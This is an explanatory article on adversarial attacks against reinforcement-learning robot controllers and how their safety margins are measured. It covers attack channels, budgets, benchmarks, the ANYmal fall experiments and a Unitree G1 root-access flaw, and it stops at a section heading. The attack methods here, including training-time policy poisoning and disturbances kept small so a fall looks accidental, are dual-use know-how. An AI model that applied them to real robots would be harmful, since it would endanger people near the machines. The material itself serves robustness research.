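# Robustness to adversarial attacks in safety-critical robot control with reinforcement learning

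## Learned robot controllers and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. Engineers now use it to build controllers for robots that walk, drive and fly. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. An adversarial attack on such a robot is a disturbance chosen by a person or a search algorithm to make the robot fail, for example by falling over or breaking a speed limit. Robustness is the ability to stay safe despite the attack.

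Research on attacks against learned robot controllers draws on control theory and image recognition. Control theorists have long worked out how much disturbance a machine can absorb before it becomes unstable. In the 2010s, image recognition researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. A learned robot controller faces both problems, because it is a neural network that also has to keep a heavy body upright.

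### The control loop

A walking robot's controller repeats a short cycle dozens of times a second. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for a humanoid with twelve motorised joints, six in each leg. An inertial measurement unit (a small sensor for rotation and acceleration) measures how the body tilts and turns, and encoders in the joints measure their angles and speeds. The robot's state is estimated from these readings. The policy receives this estimate, the user's command, the phase of the stride and its own previous action, which together make 50 numbers per time step. It receives these numbers for the current step and recent past steps, 21 in all, so its full input is 1,050 numbers.

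The policy returns twelve numbers, which set a target angle for each joint. It does this 50 times a second. Between decisions a much simpler controller, running 500 times a second, turns each target into a motor torque:

torque = K_P × (target angle − actual angle) − K_D × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that slows the joint down. Together with gravity and ground contact, they determine how the body moves, and the sensors then measure its new state.

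The policy has incomplete information about the robot even without an attack. The humanoid has no sensor for its own forward speed, so Wu and colleagues set those inputs to zero on the real robot and relied on the recent history to supply that information. The policy also doesn't have to run on the robot. In the *ADAPT* (2026) experiments, it ran on a separate laptop that received sensor data from a Unitree G1, a humanoid widely used in research laboratories, and sent back joint targets. Anyone able to alter that traffic could change both the policy's inputs and its outputs.

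Some controllers add simple emergency rules. The software that accompanies *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for robots that imitate human motion, damps the joints if the sensor data are stale, a joint passes its limits, or the pelvis tilts beyond about 60 degrees. Rules like these catch gross faults but not a tilt reading that is wrong by three degrees.

### The mathematical model

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted reward:

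maximise E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

The discount factor sets how much weight training gives to later rewards. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that a factor of 0.97 helped for walking at a commanded speed and 0.99 helped for imitating human movement with the whole body. For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for about 22% of its full value at 0.97 and about 61% at 0.99.

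Designers choose the reward. Seo and colleagues used a reward with fewer than ten terms for walking. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed, lifting its feet properly and every step without a fall, and loses reward for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily.

Real robots never have direct access to the state s, only to sensor readings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), therefore uses a "partially observable" version of the model, in which the policy receives an observation x instead of s. An observation attack changes x while leaving s unchanged. A later extension of the model, the state-adversarial decision process, explicitly includes an opponent that makes this change.

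A single sum of rewards has an awkward property for safety: good speed can pay for a few dangerous moments. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two accounts apart. It adds a safety cost c, for example 1 for every time step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise, and a limit d:

maximise E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) subject to E( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ) ≤ d

This kind of training is called safe reinforcement learning. The E in the formula denotes an average over many runs under training conditions, so a single run may exceed the limit, and the formula provides no guarantee when an attacker deliberately chooses bad conditions.

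### Training in simulation

Trial and error on a real humanoid would mean thousands of falls, so almost all of the training happens in simulation. The LocoMuJoCo team trained each of its policies for real robots on 4,096 simulated robots at once, for 153 million steps in total. At 50 steps a second, that is about 35 days of continuous movement, but the training took about 50 minutes on one graphics card.

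A simulator never matches the real machine exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics, sensor noise and pushes at random so that the policy has to cope with a range of robots and floors. Wu and colleagues randomly varied the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.5, changed the body's mass by −2 to +5 kg, shifted its centre of mass by up to 10 cm along each axis and delayed the actions by a random number of time steps. They also pushed the robot at random every ten seconds, changing the body's speed by up to 2 metres a second. The resulting policies worked on the physical robot without further training.

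A robot that has survived all this is robust to ordinary bad luck, but random variation is a poor way to find rare combinations of disturbances. Suppose a robot falls only if small pushes come from a particular one of four sides at each of twenty successive moments. Random pushes would match that pattern about once in a trillion tries, but an opponent who watches the robot sway and pushes accordingly could find it quickly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about walking controllers in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, and they found that policies trained with domain randomisation still had such weaknesses.

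### Attack channels

An attack channel is the place in the loop where the adversary interferes. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, write the physical side of the loop as two equations:

next state: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; μ) + νₜ

observation: oₜ = g(sₜ) + ωₜ

Here μ stands for physical properties such as mass and friction, ν for a disturbance to the motion and ω for a sensing error. An adversary can choose any of the three. It can also change the action a before it reaches the motors, or the command given to the policy.

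Shi and colleagues attacked a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, through three channels, namely observations, commands and outside forces. They falsified the robot's estimate of its own orientation but left the joint angles alone, because modern joint encoders are almost free of error and orientation estimates are not. The adversary could also command speeds of up to half a metre a second forwards, backwards or sideways. A user might well give any one of these commands, but no sensible user would choose the adversary's sequence. Finally, the adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis and apply forces to the feet that imitate stumbling and slipping. The team applied these forces only in simulation because it could not apply them precisely to the real robot.

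Attacks on actions are rarer in work on legged robots. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier study that used an evolutionary algorithm to find harmful joint torques for "Ant", a simplified simulated body. They object that extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice and that the study didn't include a real robot. Their objection is weaker when an attacker controls the software between the policy and the motors.

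The last channel is other moving agents. Koren and colleagues searched for pedestrian movements that would make a self-driving car crash. In such an attack, the car's sensors report the pedestrian's true position. A push likewise involves no false readings. Comparing one sensor with another may expose a falsified reading, but it doesn't help against a real obstacle or push.

All of these attacks target a controller that has finished training, but an attacker can also interfere during training. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, considered an attacker who alters what a program observes while it is learning to play the video game Pong, so that it learns a policy of the attacker's choosing. Poisoned training is a separate problem with separate defences. Attacks on finished controllers leave the network unchanged and exploit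 weaknesses that remain after training that nobody tampered with.

### Budget and access

Any robot falls if pushed hard enough, so an attack is informative only if its size is limited. This limit, called the budget and written ε, is the largest change the adversary may make. In the common "maximum" form, no single number in the input may change by more than ε. That suits images, where every number is a brightness. A robot's inputs mix angles, speeds and forces, and Mandlekar and colleagues point out that using one fixed step size for all of them causes scaling problems. Budgets for robots therefore work better when set separately for each quantity, in physical units such as degrees of tilt error or newtons of force. Shi and colleagues also limited how fast the disturbance could change, because real sensor errors do not jump back and forth fifty times a second.

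The other thing to fix is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the policy's internals, meaning its structure and all its weights. The simplest white-box method, the fast gradient sign method, appears in Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*:

change to the input = ε × sign( ∇ₓJ )

J measures how far the policy's output has moved from the action it would normally choose. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each input number increases J. The attacker then shifts every number by the full ε in the direction that increases J.

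A chosen disturbance does more harm than random noise that changes each reading by the same amount, because its effects add up instead of mostly cancelling. Suppose a policy responds linearly to 1,050 inputs, with equal weight on each, and changing any one input shifts the output by one unit. If all the changes push in the harmful direction, the total shift is 1,050 units. If each change has a random sign, the typical total is the square root of 1,050, or about 32 units, so the chosen disturbance has roughly thirty times the effect. Real networks are not linear and do not weight their inputs equally, so the true ratio will differ, but the same reasoning explains how a robot can tolerate noisy sensors and still fail under an attack of the same size.

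A black-box attacker cannot see the policy's internals and can only watch the robot's behaviour or train a substitute policy. Huang and colleagues trained a substitute for the same task, computed the attack on it and applied that attack to the target. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the target, but in most of the Atari games tested it still did significant damage even when the substitute was trained with a different learning algorithm. A substitute robot policy takes little time or hardware to train. Seo and colleagues have published code that trains a walking policy for the G1 in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The Atari results don't show whether attacks transfer between robot policies as readily as between game-playing ones.

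### Why an attack is a sequence

When a robot takes a wrong action, its body moves into a worse state, and its next observation comes from that state. The next action then has to deal with both the old mistake and the new disturbance. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because mislabeling one picture doesn't affect the next.

A toy model makes the difference visible. Let xₜ be the robot's tilt error in degrees at step t, and let a decent controller remove a tenth of it at every step while a disturbance dₜ adds to it:

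xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + dₜ

A single one-degree disturbance has almost disappeared after 50 steps, or one second. If the same disturbance occurs at every step, the error grows to ten degrees and stays there, even though the controller is equally good in both cases. The danger is greater on a real robot, because beyond a certain tilt it can no longer get its feet under its body in time, and errors start to grow instead of shrinking.

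The attacker therefore also faces a sequential decision problem. At every step it observes the state and chooses a disturbance, with the distant goal of making the robot fall. Reinforcement learning is good at such problems, and Shi and colleagues used it to train the attacker.

### The first demonstrations

Most of these ideas date from 2017. Behzadan and Munir published in January, and in February Huang and colleagues reported the first attacks on finished policies, using programs trained by three different algorithms to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more, even though the altered frames were identical to the originals after conversion to ordinary 8-bit images. Working independently, Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), tried attacking only when the program's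 estimate of future reward was high. Lin and colleagues tried to lure a program into a bad position over several moves. These attacks all altered images, but two studies from the same year showed that the weakness does not depend on having thousands of pixels to change. Mandlekar and colleagues attacked policies that controlled simulated bodies, including a hopper and a two-legged walker, and received only joint angles and speeds. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, did the same and showed that performance drops even under a crude attack that tries several random disturbances at each step and keeps the one that leads to the worst action. None of these experiments involved a physical robot.

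### How real the threat is

Outside a laboratory, an attacker first needs access to the robot. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed a way to take over the Unitree G1 EDU, a separately sold version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. According to INCIBE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an attacker within wireless range could gain root access (full administrator control) without pairing or credentials. The record covers firmware up to version 1.5.2 and rates the severity at 7.7 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) identifies the affected computer as the robot's Locomotion PC. It also reports that the route Laflamme demonstrated relied on a valid Unitree user account, though not necessarily the owner's.

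*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme on possible uses of this access, including tampering with the perception and movement software and disabling collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Root access opens the observation, command and action channels described above all at once, and it probably lets the attacker copy the policy, which would make a white-box attack possible.

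Unitree closed the gap in its cloud service in July. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company released new firmware on 1 September that is said to block the rest, but that Laflamme has not checked it.

Other robots have had security flaws too. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that gave root access to four Unitree models. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database that lists 255 flaws specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in, and that only 127 had a confirmed fix.

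These cases show only that attackers can gain access. Somebody with root on a humanoid can make it fall by switching off the motors, so they don't need a subtle three-degree error. Small, well-chosen disturbances matter more to an attacker who has only partial access, or who wants to stay below the emergency limits and make the fall look like an accident. One of the unfixed flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, lets a modified app join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator. This gives an attacker partial access similar to that of the malicious user Shi and colleagues simulated.

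### The adversary as a stand-in for bad luck

Many engineers attack their own robots to prepare them for ordinary faults and disturbances, not for a real attacker. Borrowing from robust control, they reason that a robot that stays safe under the worst disturbance within a given bound stays safe under every disturbance within that bound, whatever its cause. This approach is useful because it doesn't require the probability of each disturbance, which engineers don't have for unusual sensor faults or difficult ground.

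Natural errors can also resemble attacks. An orientation estimate that has drifted tends to stay wrong in the same direction for a while, and in the toy model above a persistent error does ten times the harm of one that occurs once. Independent random noise at every step is the easiest kind to simulate, but it largely cancels out and so understates the danger. Shi and colleagues chose their attack channels because they considered sensor noise, outside disturbances and hazardous commands the main sources of failure in the field, and they kept the attacks within ranges suggested by field experience. Mandlekar and colleagues used their adversary partly to represent the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot.

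A controller built for the worst case may walk slowly or stiffly on the many days when the worst case does not occur. Pattanaik and colleagues call this conservatism the known drawback of robust control. The approach also depends on having found the true worst case. If an adversary fails to topple the robot, the robot may be safe, or the search for attacks may have been poor. This ambiguity affects every attempt to quantify the safety margin.

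## What a safety margin under attack is and how it is measured

The safety margin under attack is the largest attack budget at which a robot stays safe whatever the adversary does. Few controllers come with a known margin. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) notes that conventional walking controllers typically don't explicitly represent how much disturbance they can take before they fail, so engineers often assess robustness only after deployment. A robot simple enough to analyze by hand shows what measuring the margin involves.

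### A robot that brakes for a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m

The robot starts braking once its distance sensor reads 1.3 m, and it keeps braking until it stands still. Without interference, it stops 0.3 m short of the wall, and hitting the wall counts as failure.

An adversary can now add an error to the sensor reading. If the wall appears 0.2 m further away than it is, the robot starts braking at a true distance of 1.1 m and stops with 0.1 m to spare. With an error of 0.3 m it stops exactly at the wall, and any larger error causes a crash. The margin is therefore 0.3 m of sensor error.

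Another adversary might weaken the brakes. The robot has 1.3 m to stop, so it needs a deceleration of at least 2² / (2 × 1.3) = 1.54 m/s². The margin is the 0.46 m/s² of braking it can lose and still stop in time.

These two margins don't protect the robot against both attacks at once. It survives a sensor error of 0.2 m alone, and it survives a braking loss of 0.3 m/s² alone. Together they leave it 1.1 m in which to stop when it needs 1.18 m, and it hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. For a sensor error e and a braking loss b, the robot stops in time only if

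2 / (2 − b) ≤ 1.3 − e

The margin over two channels is thus a curve. A braking loss of 0.3 m/s² cuts the tolerable sensor error from 0.3 m to 0.12 m. Real controllers are also more vulnerable to combined attacks. Shi and colleagues could not topple the ANYmal robot by attacking any single channel within their limits, but they could by attacking any pair.

### Four measures

In the formulas below, δₜ is the disturbance at time step t, and an attack is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run.

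The most direct measure is the smallest budget that causes failure:

ε_fail = smallest ε for which some attack with |δₜ| ≤ ε at every step makes the robot fail

For the braking robot, this threshold is 0.3 m of sensor error. Schott and colleagues give the equivalent formula for a single decision by a neural network, which looks for the nearest altered input x′ that changes the output:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) ≠ f(x′)

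For a robot, failure has to be a physical event, such as a fall or a collision. A change in the policy's output is too weak a test, because the policy can choose a slightly wrong action and recover a moment later.

A second approach fixes the budget and asks how much harm an attack can do within it:

worst cost(ε) = maximum of E(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …) over all attacks with |δₜ| ≤ ε

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack's effectiveness as the cost under attack minus the cost without an attack. If a crash costs 1, the braking robot's worst cost is 0 at a budget of 0.2 m and 1 at a budget of 0.4 m. Measuring cost at a fixed budget is convenient for comparing several controllers, but a cost of 0 doesn't show whether the robot had 20 cm or 1 mm to spare.

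Some researchers also report the violation rate, the number of violations divided by the number of time steps. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports it because an attack that ends a run early can lower the total cost while doing more damage.

The closest approach to the unsafe region gives earlier warning:

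closest approach(ε) = minimum of h(sₜ) over all time steps and all attacks with |δₜ| ≤ ε

Here h(s) is the distance between the state s and the unsafe region. For the braking robot, this is the distance to the wall. Its closest approach is 0.3 − ε metres, down to a minimum of zero, so an engineer can see the distance shrink as ε grows, before any crash occurs. For a walking robot, h is harder to define, because a tilt that is harmless while the body is swinging back upright may be impossible to recover from while it is tilting further. A useful h therefore has to include speeds as well as angles.

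The last measure is a certified bound, which comes from a proof:

for every attack with |δₜ| ≤ ε, cost ≤ B

The braking robot can be proved safe when no reading is wrong by more than 0.25 m, because it then starts braking at least 1.05 m from the wall and needs only 1 m to stop. This holds whether the errors are constant, random or cleverly timed. The proof also depends on the assumed braking deceleration. If the actual deceleration is only 0.1 m/s² lower, the stopping distance rises to 1.053 m, and the robot could touch the wall even with every sensor error within 0.25 m.

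A bound can also be correct but too loose to use. Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on a policy's safety cost under observation attacks. The bound depends on how far an attack within the budget can shift the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Yet if the attack can shift the probabilities by 1%, the bound is above 980. It falls below 100 only if the shift is about 0.25% or less.

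### Bounds from above and below

Nobody can try every possible attack on a real controller, so the true margin is usually unknown. Attacks and proofs confine it from opposite sides:

largest budget with a proof of safety ≤ true margin ≤ smallest budget with a successful attack

Suppose the braking robot's true margin is 0.3 m. A tester crashes it with an error of 0.35 m, which gives an upper bound on the margin, and an analyst proves that it is safe up to 0.25 m, which gives a lower bound. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a sharper proof would raise the lower bound. A failed attack changes neither. If the tester tries badly timed errors of 0.32 m and the robot stops safely, it is still unsafe at 0.32 m because better-timed errors of that size could crash it.

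The bounds are reversed for safety cost at a fixed attack budget. The cost an attack causes is a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and a proof gives an upper bound.

The upper bound on the margin is closer to the true margin when the search finds stronger attacks. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five attack objectives on 80 combinations of four agents and 20 simulated tasks. The agents control robots from camera images and use a "world model", a learned prediction of how the scene will change. The objective that was most often the strongest, lowering the agent's own estimate of its future reward, came first in only 32 of the 80 combinations. A tester who used it alone would have overestimated the agents' robustness in the other 48.

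A common way to look for the threshold is to scale down a successful attack. Shi and colleagues did this with a learned attack on ANYmal and found that the robot fell with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but not with errors of up to 2. The fall is firm evidence that the margin is below 3 degrees, but the survival is weaker evidence that it is above 2, because an attack designed for 3 degrees may not be the best one available at 2.

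### Why random testing misleads

Suppose the braking robot's sensor error takes a new random value every 0.02 seconds, with all values between −0.4 m and +0.4 m equally likely. The error budget now exceeds the safety margin, so some sequences of errors cause a crash, but random errors almost never produce such a sequence.

The robot travels 4 cm between readings. From 1.7 m onwards, a sufficiently negative error can make it brake early, and one such reading is enough because it then keeps braking. To brake too late, it must get a reading above 1.3 m every single time until it is less than 1 m from the wall. If one reading falls at exactly 1.7 m, the chances of this at the next 17 readings are 95%, 90%, 85% and so on down to 15%:

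0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × … × 0.15 ≈ 0.000005

That is about 5 in a million. A tester who made 1,000 runs would have a more than 99% chance of seeing no crash. An adversary who holds the error at +0.4 m causes a crash every time, because the robot starts braking at 0.9 m and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

A faster sensor makes the random test even more reassuring. With a reading every 0.01 seconds, the chance of a crash drops below one in a billion, while the constant error is as dangerous as before. (The interval between readings also costs the robot up to 4 cm of its margin at the slower rate, which the figure of 0.3 m ignores.)

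In simulations of a cart that balances a pole, the effect of an error depended heavily on how long it lasted. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared several learned controllers under random noise, sustained errors and brief errors. Sustained errors lowered performance far more than random noise did, and at smaller magnitudes. A false sensor reading that lasted two time steps had no effect on any of the controllers, even at very high values.

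Rare failures can also go unnoticed under ordinary operating conditions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 practice runs for each. The median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs from randomly chosen starting poses. Testing it on 300,000 random runs, more than were used to train it, would have given less than a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

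As an alternative to random testing, they trained a second network to predict which starting poses were likely to cause a fall, using data from earlier versions of the humanoid, which fell more often. For each run, they drew many poses from the ordinary distribution and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. This found a fall after a median of 33 runs, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In simulated driving, the median speed-up was 198 times. The method relies on earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one, so it could miss a weakness that appeared only late in training.

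Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often the humanoid falls under ordinary conditions. They tested risky poses more often and gave each of those results less weight to correct for the uneven sampling. Estimating the true rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. Such a failure rate is different from a safety margin under attack. For example, the braking robot crashes 5 times in a million under one kind of random error, but it may crash more often when an attacker chooses the error.

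Many tests of walking robots use a fixed list of pushes instead of random ones. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoids, reports the largest push for which the robot's survival rate, averaged over four directions, is above 80%. A robot could meet this standard by surviving every push from three directions and only 21% of pushes from the fourth, which is the direction an adversary would always choose.

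Measuring the margin separately for each direction avoids this problem. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) measured the sudden change in speed at which a walking robot's survival rate falls to 50%. With the proposed learned controller, this threshold was 4.19 m/s for pushes to the left and 3.80 m/s to the right. For backward pushes, the robot still survived 70.3% of the time at 5 m/s, the strongest push tried, so the experiment found no threshold in that direction. The paper also warns that a learned policy's results depend strongly on the disturbances used in training, and that a rival policy could be optimised for the same test.

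### Why average reward is a poor measure of safety

Suppose the braking robot earns 100 points for each quick, safe stop and nothing for a crash. One crash in a thousand runs lowers its average to 99.9. A more cautious robot that never crashes but arrives a little later might earn 95 points every time, so it would rank second by average reward.

In simulated walking robots too, a controller that earns more reward can survive fewer disturbances. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which AI coding agents design controllers, includes a two-legged walker. A hand-designed controller that earned 69% of the reward of a policy trained by reinforcement learning survived all four disturbances in the test, while a controller that matched the trained policy's reward survived none.

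Averaging reward per step can also inflate the score of a controller that fails early. Glossop divided each run's total reward by the number of steps the run lasted. Under strong sustained disturbances, one controller scored higher than the others because it failed quickly, so its total was divided by fewer steps.

Reward is also a poor target for the adversary. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary only to minimise the walking policy's reward, the robot followed its speed commands badly and strained its joints, but it didn't fall. An evaluation using only this adversary would have missed the robot's most dangerous weakness.

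Some researchers now report the worst runs separately. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the lowest reward under attack and the average over the worst 1% and 5% of runs. With one existing defence, SA-Reg, a simulated walker's lowest reward averaged 714, with a standard deviation of 743. Separately trained or tested copies can therefore differ greatly, which an ordinary average would hide. But a low reward could mean that the walker fell over or merely walked slowly, so researchers still need to count unsafe events separately.

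### Why budgets are hard to compare

A budget in newtons cannot be converted to degrees of sensor error, and even two budgets in newtons may not be comparable if the forces last for different lengths of time. Glossop illustrates sustained disturbances of 2 and 4.5 newtons to the cart's motor, and a brief one of 110 newtons that lasts two steps.

Normalisation makes budgets harder to compare. Engineers usually rescale a neural network's inputs to similar sizes, and many papers state the budget in these rescaled units. Suppose one team divides the braking robot's sensor reading by the sensor's range of 10 m, another divides it by a typical variation of 1.5 m, and both test at ε = 0.05. The first team has allowed an error of 0.5 m, which causes a crash, while the second has allowed a harmless 0.075 m. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports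 that a simulated four-legged robot fell more often as the budget grew, with the clearest differences between attacks at ε = 0.035. A reader can't convert that number into degrees of tilt without knowing how the inputs were scaled.

The way a budget adds up over time matters as well. Most of the measures above limit each disturbance separately. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead limits the total over a run of T steps:

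( ‖δ₁‖ᵖ + ‖δ₂‖ᵖ + … + ‖δ_T‖ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ ε

An adversary can crash the braking robot by adding 0.35 m to the eight readings between 1.3 m and 1 m. The size of this attack is 0.35 under a limit on each reading, 0.99 under a total with p = 2, and 2.8 under a total with p = 1. A budget of 0.5 therefore includes this attack only if the limit applies to each reading. A robot proved safe up to 0.5 under either total could still crash under this attack.

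A budget may also be too large for any controller to withstand. If the adversary can disable the braking robot's brakes completely, a crash doesn't show whether the robot's policy is good. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some attacks make a task unsolvable for even the best possible policy, and that an attack of fixed strength may be too destructive or too mild. The paper proposes adjusting the strength to how critical the robot's current state is. This may help with training, but it makes the margin harder to state as a single figure.

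### What robustness benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and tests for comparing methods. To estimate a safety margin under attack, a benchmark needs an adaptive adversary, one that responds to the robot's state during a run and that its designer can tune against the robot's defence. Benchmarks differ in how much of this adaptation they support.

| Benchmark | Simulated robots | What it reports | Source of disturbance |
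|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym (2021) | Cart-pole, small drone | Tracking error, share of time in violation | Noise, sustained and brief disturbances; a second agent can apply forces |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | More than 60 tasks | Mainly reward | Mainly random noise; accepts any adversary |
| ARB4WM (2026) | 20 camera-based tasks | Reward or success across several budgets | Attacks computed from the agent's internals |
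| ControlHarbor (2026) | Hopper, walker, humanoid | Share of runs in which the robot stays upright and moves forward | Set disturbances, including a 75-newton push |

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these. Users can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, and can use any algorithm as the adversary. As an example, Gu and colleagues gave a large language model a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and had it generate false observations for a simulated four-legged robot. These lowered the reward more than random noise of similar size. The model responds to the robot's current state but was not trained to defeat this particular policy, so the result probably underestimates how much damage a dedicated adversary could do. Most of the other experiments used random noise or preset changes to the robot and its surroundings.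 Gu and colleagues recorded safety cost for two safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also under random noise.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing with a fully adaptive adversary. Their attacks use the agent's weights and current internal state, and can also account for a defence that filters the camera image. Image compression and smoothing restored some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for them. A test in which the attacker does not account for the defence therefore overestimates the safety margin.

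The results also show that chosen disturbances do more harm than random ones. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, scored 0.82 out of 1 on ten control tasks under random noise, but 0.42 under an attack that disrupted its predictions at the same budgets. This score is an average over a range of budgets, so it doesn't show the budget at which an agent starts to fail. For example, over budgets from 0 to 0.6 m, the braking robot would score 0.5 because it never crashes in the first half of the range and always crashes in the second. A robot that crashed in half its runs at every budget, however small, would get the same score.

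The older *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) has better tools for measuring safety itself. It expresses each safety rule as a function c(x, u) of the robot's state x and the controller's action u, which must not rise above zero. The software evaluates these functions at every time step, so a user can find how close the robot came to breaking a rule by taking the largest value of c in a run. A user could also let a second agent choose the forces on the robot and reduce that agent's budget until the robot survives. Yuan and colleagues suggest using such an agent for adversarial training, but their own robustness tests varied the length of the cart's pole and added random noise to its motor force. A controller trained against an adversary that disturbed the motor coped well with the noise, but less well with a pole of a different length.

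## Making a four-legged robot fall: the ANYmal experiments

In 2024, Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich attacked a walking controller that rarely failed in the field. The controller had run on the four-legged robot ANYmal and helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American contest in real underground environments. The attack used a sequence of small disturbances to make the robot lose its balance on a flat floor.

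### The two controllers

The experiments used two controllers of very different ability. The simpler one is blind, meaning it has no information about the ground ahead. It receives 48 numbers: the commanded speeds, the direction of gravity, the body's speed and rotation, the angles and speeds of the 12 joints, and its own previous joint targets. Its network has two hidden layers and no memory. Shi and colleagues trained it without random pushes and tested it in simulation.

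The field-tested controller receives the same 48 numbers and 293 more. The additional numbers include 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground, and the rest describe recent joint movements and the phase of the stride. Its network also has a memory that carries information forward from earlier steps. Takahiro Miki, first author of the 2022 paper that introduced this controller, also co-wrote the attack study.

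The adversary is another neural network, trained by reinforcement learning while the controller stays fixed. At every control step, it receives the controller's observations and outputs a disturbance. The attack is black-box in the sense that it never uses the controller's weights, but training the adversary requires a simulator in which the attacker can run the controller as often as necessary.

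### What the adversary maximises

The adversary's training objective combines a survival penalty, three bonuses and a smoothness penalty:

maximise E( Σ γᵗ (−aliveₜ + bonusₜ) ) − λ × roughness

The term aliveₜ is 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each step the robot survives. At 50 steps a second, and ignoring the discount factor, the adversary loses 50 points if the robot falls after one second and 1,000 if it is still walking after 20 seconds.

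The survival penalty alone gives little guidance early in training, when almost no attack causes a fall and nearly all attempts score the same. The bonuses reward partial progress:

bonusₜ = 0.1 g_z + 0.05 (ω_x² + ω_y²) + 5 Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ| / limitⱼ − 1)

Here g_z measures tilt and is −1 when the robot stands level, rising as it tips over. The second term rewards shaking, because ω_x and ω_y are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. The third rewards the amount by which τⱼ, the torque in joint j, exceeds a soft limit. One joint at 20% over its limit adds one point to the reward, which cancels the survival penalty for that step.

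Shi and colleagues removed parts of this objective to see which ones mattered. With the full objective, the adversary's training converged after 240 iterations and the robot fell. It took 650 iterations without the bonuses for tilt and shaking, and 720 without the torque bonus, but the robot still fell in both cases. When they removed the survival penalty and kept the bonuses, the adversary never toppled the robot, probably because a fall ends the run and the adversary can't collect any more bonuses.

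Without the roughness penalty, the adversary learned to jump back and forth between the largest disturbance in one direction and the largest in the other, which control engineers call "bang-bang" behaviour. To make the attack smoother, Shi and colleagues measured the size of the weights in each layer of the adversary's network (using the infinity norm) and penalised the product of these measures. The product is an upper bound on how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes. For example, if three layers have sizes 2, 4 and 5, the product is 40, so changing every input by 0.01 can change an output by at most 0.4.

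Smooth attacks are better models of sensor faults and drift. But a hacker who controls the robot's software has no reason to keep an attack smooth, and might succeed with smaller disturbances than this adversary needs.

### Why negating the robot's reward failed

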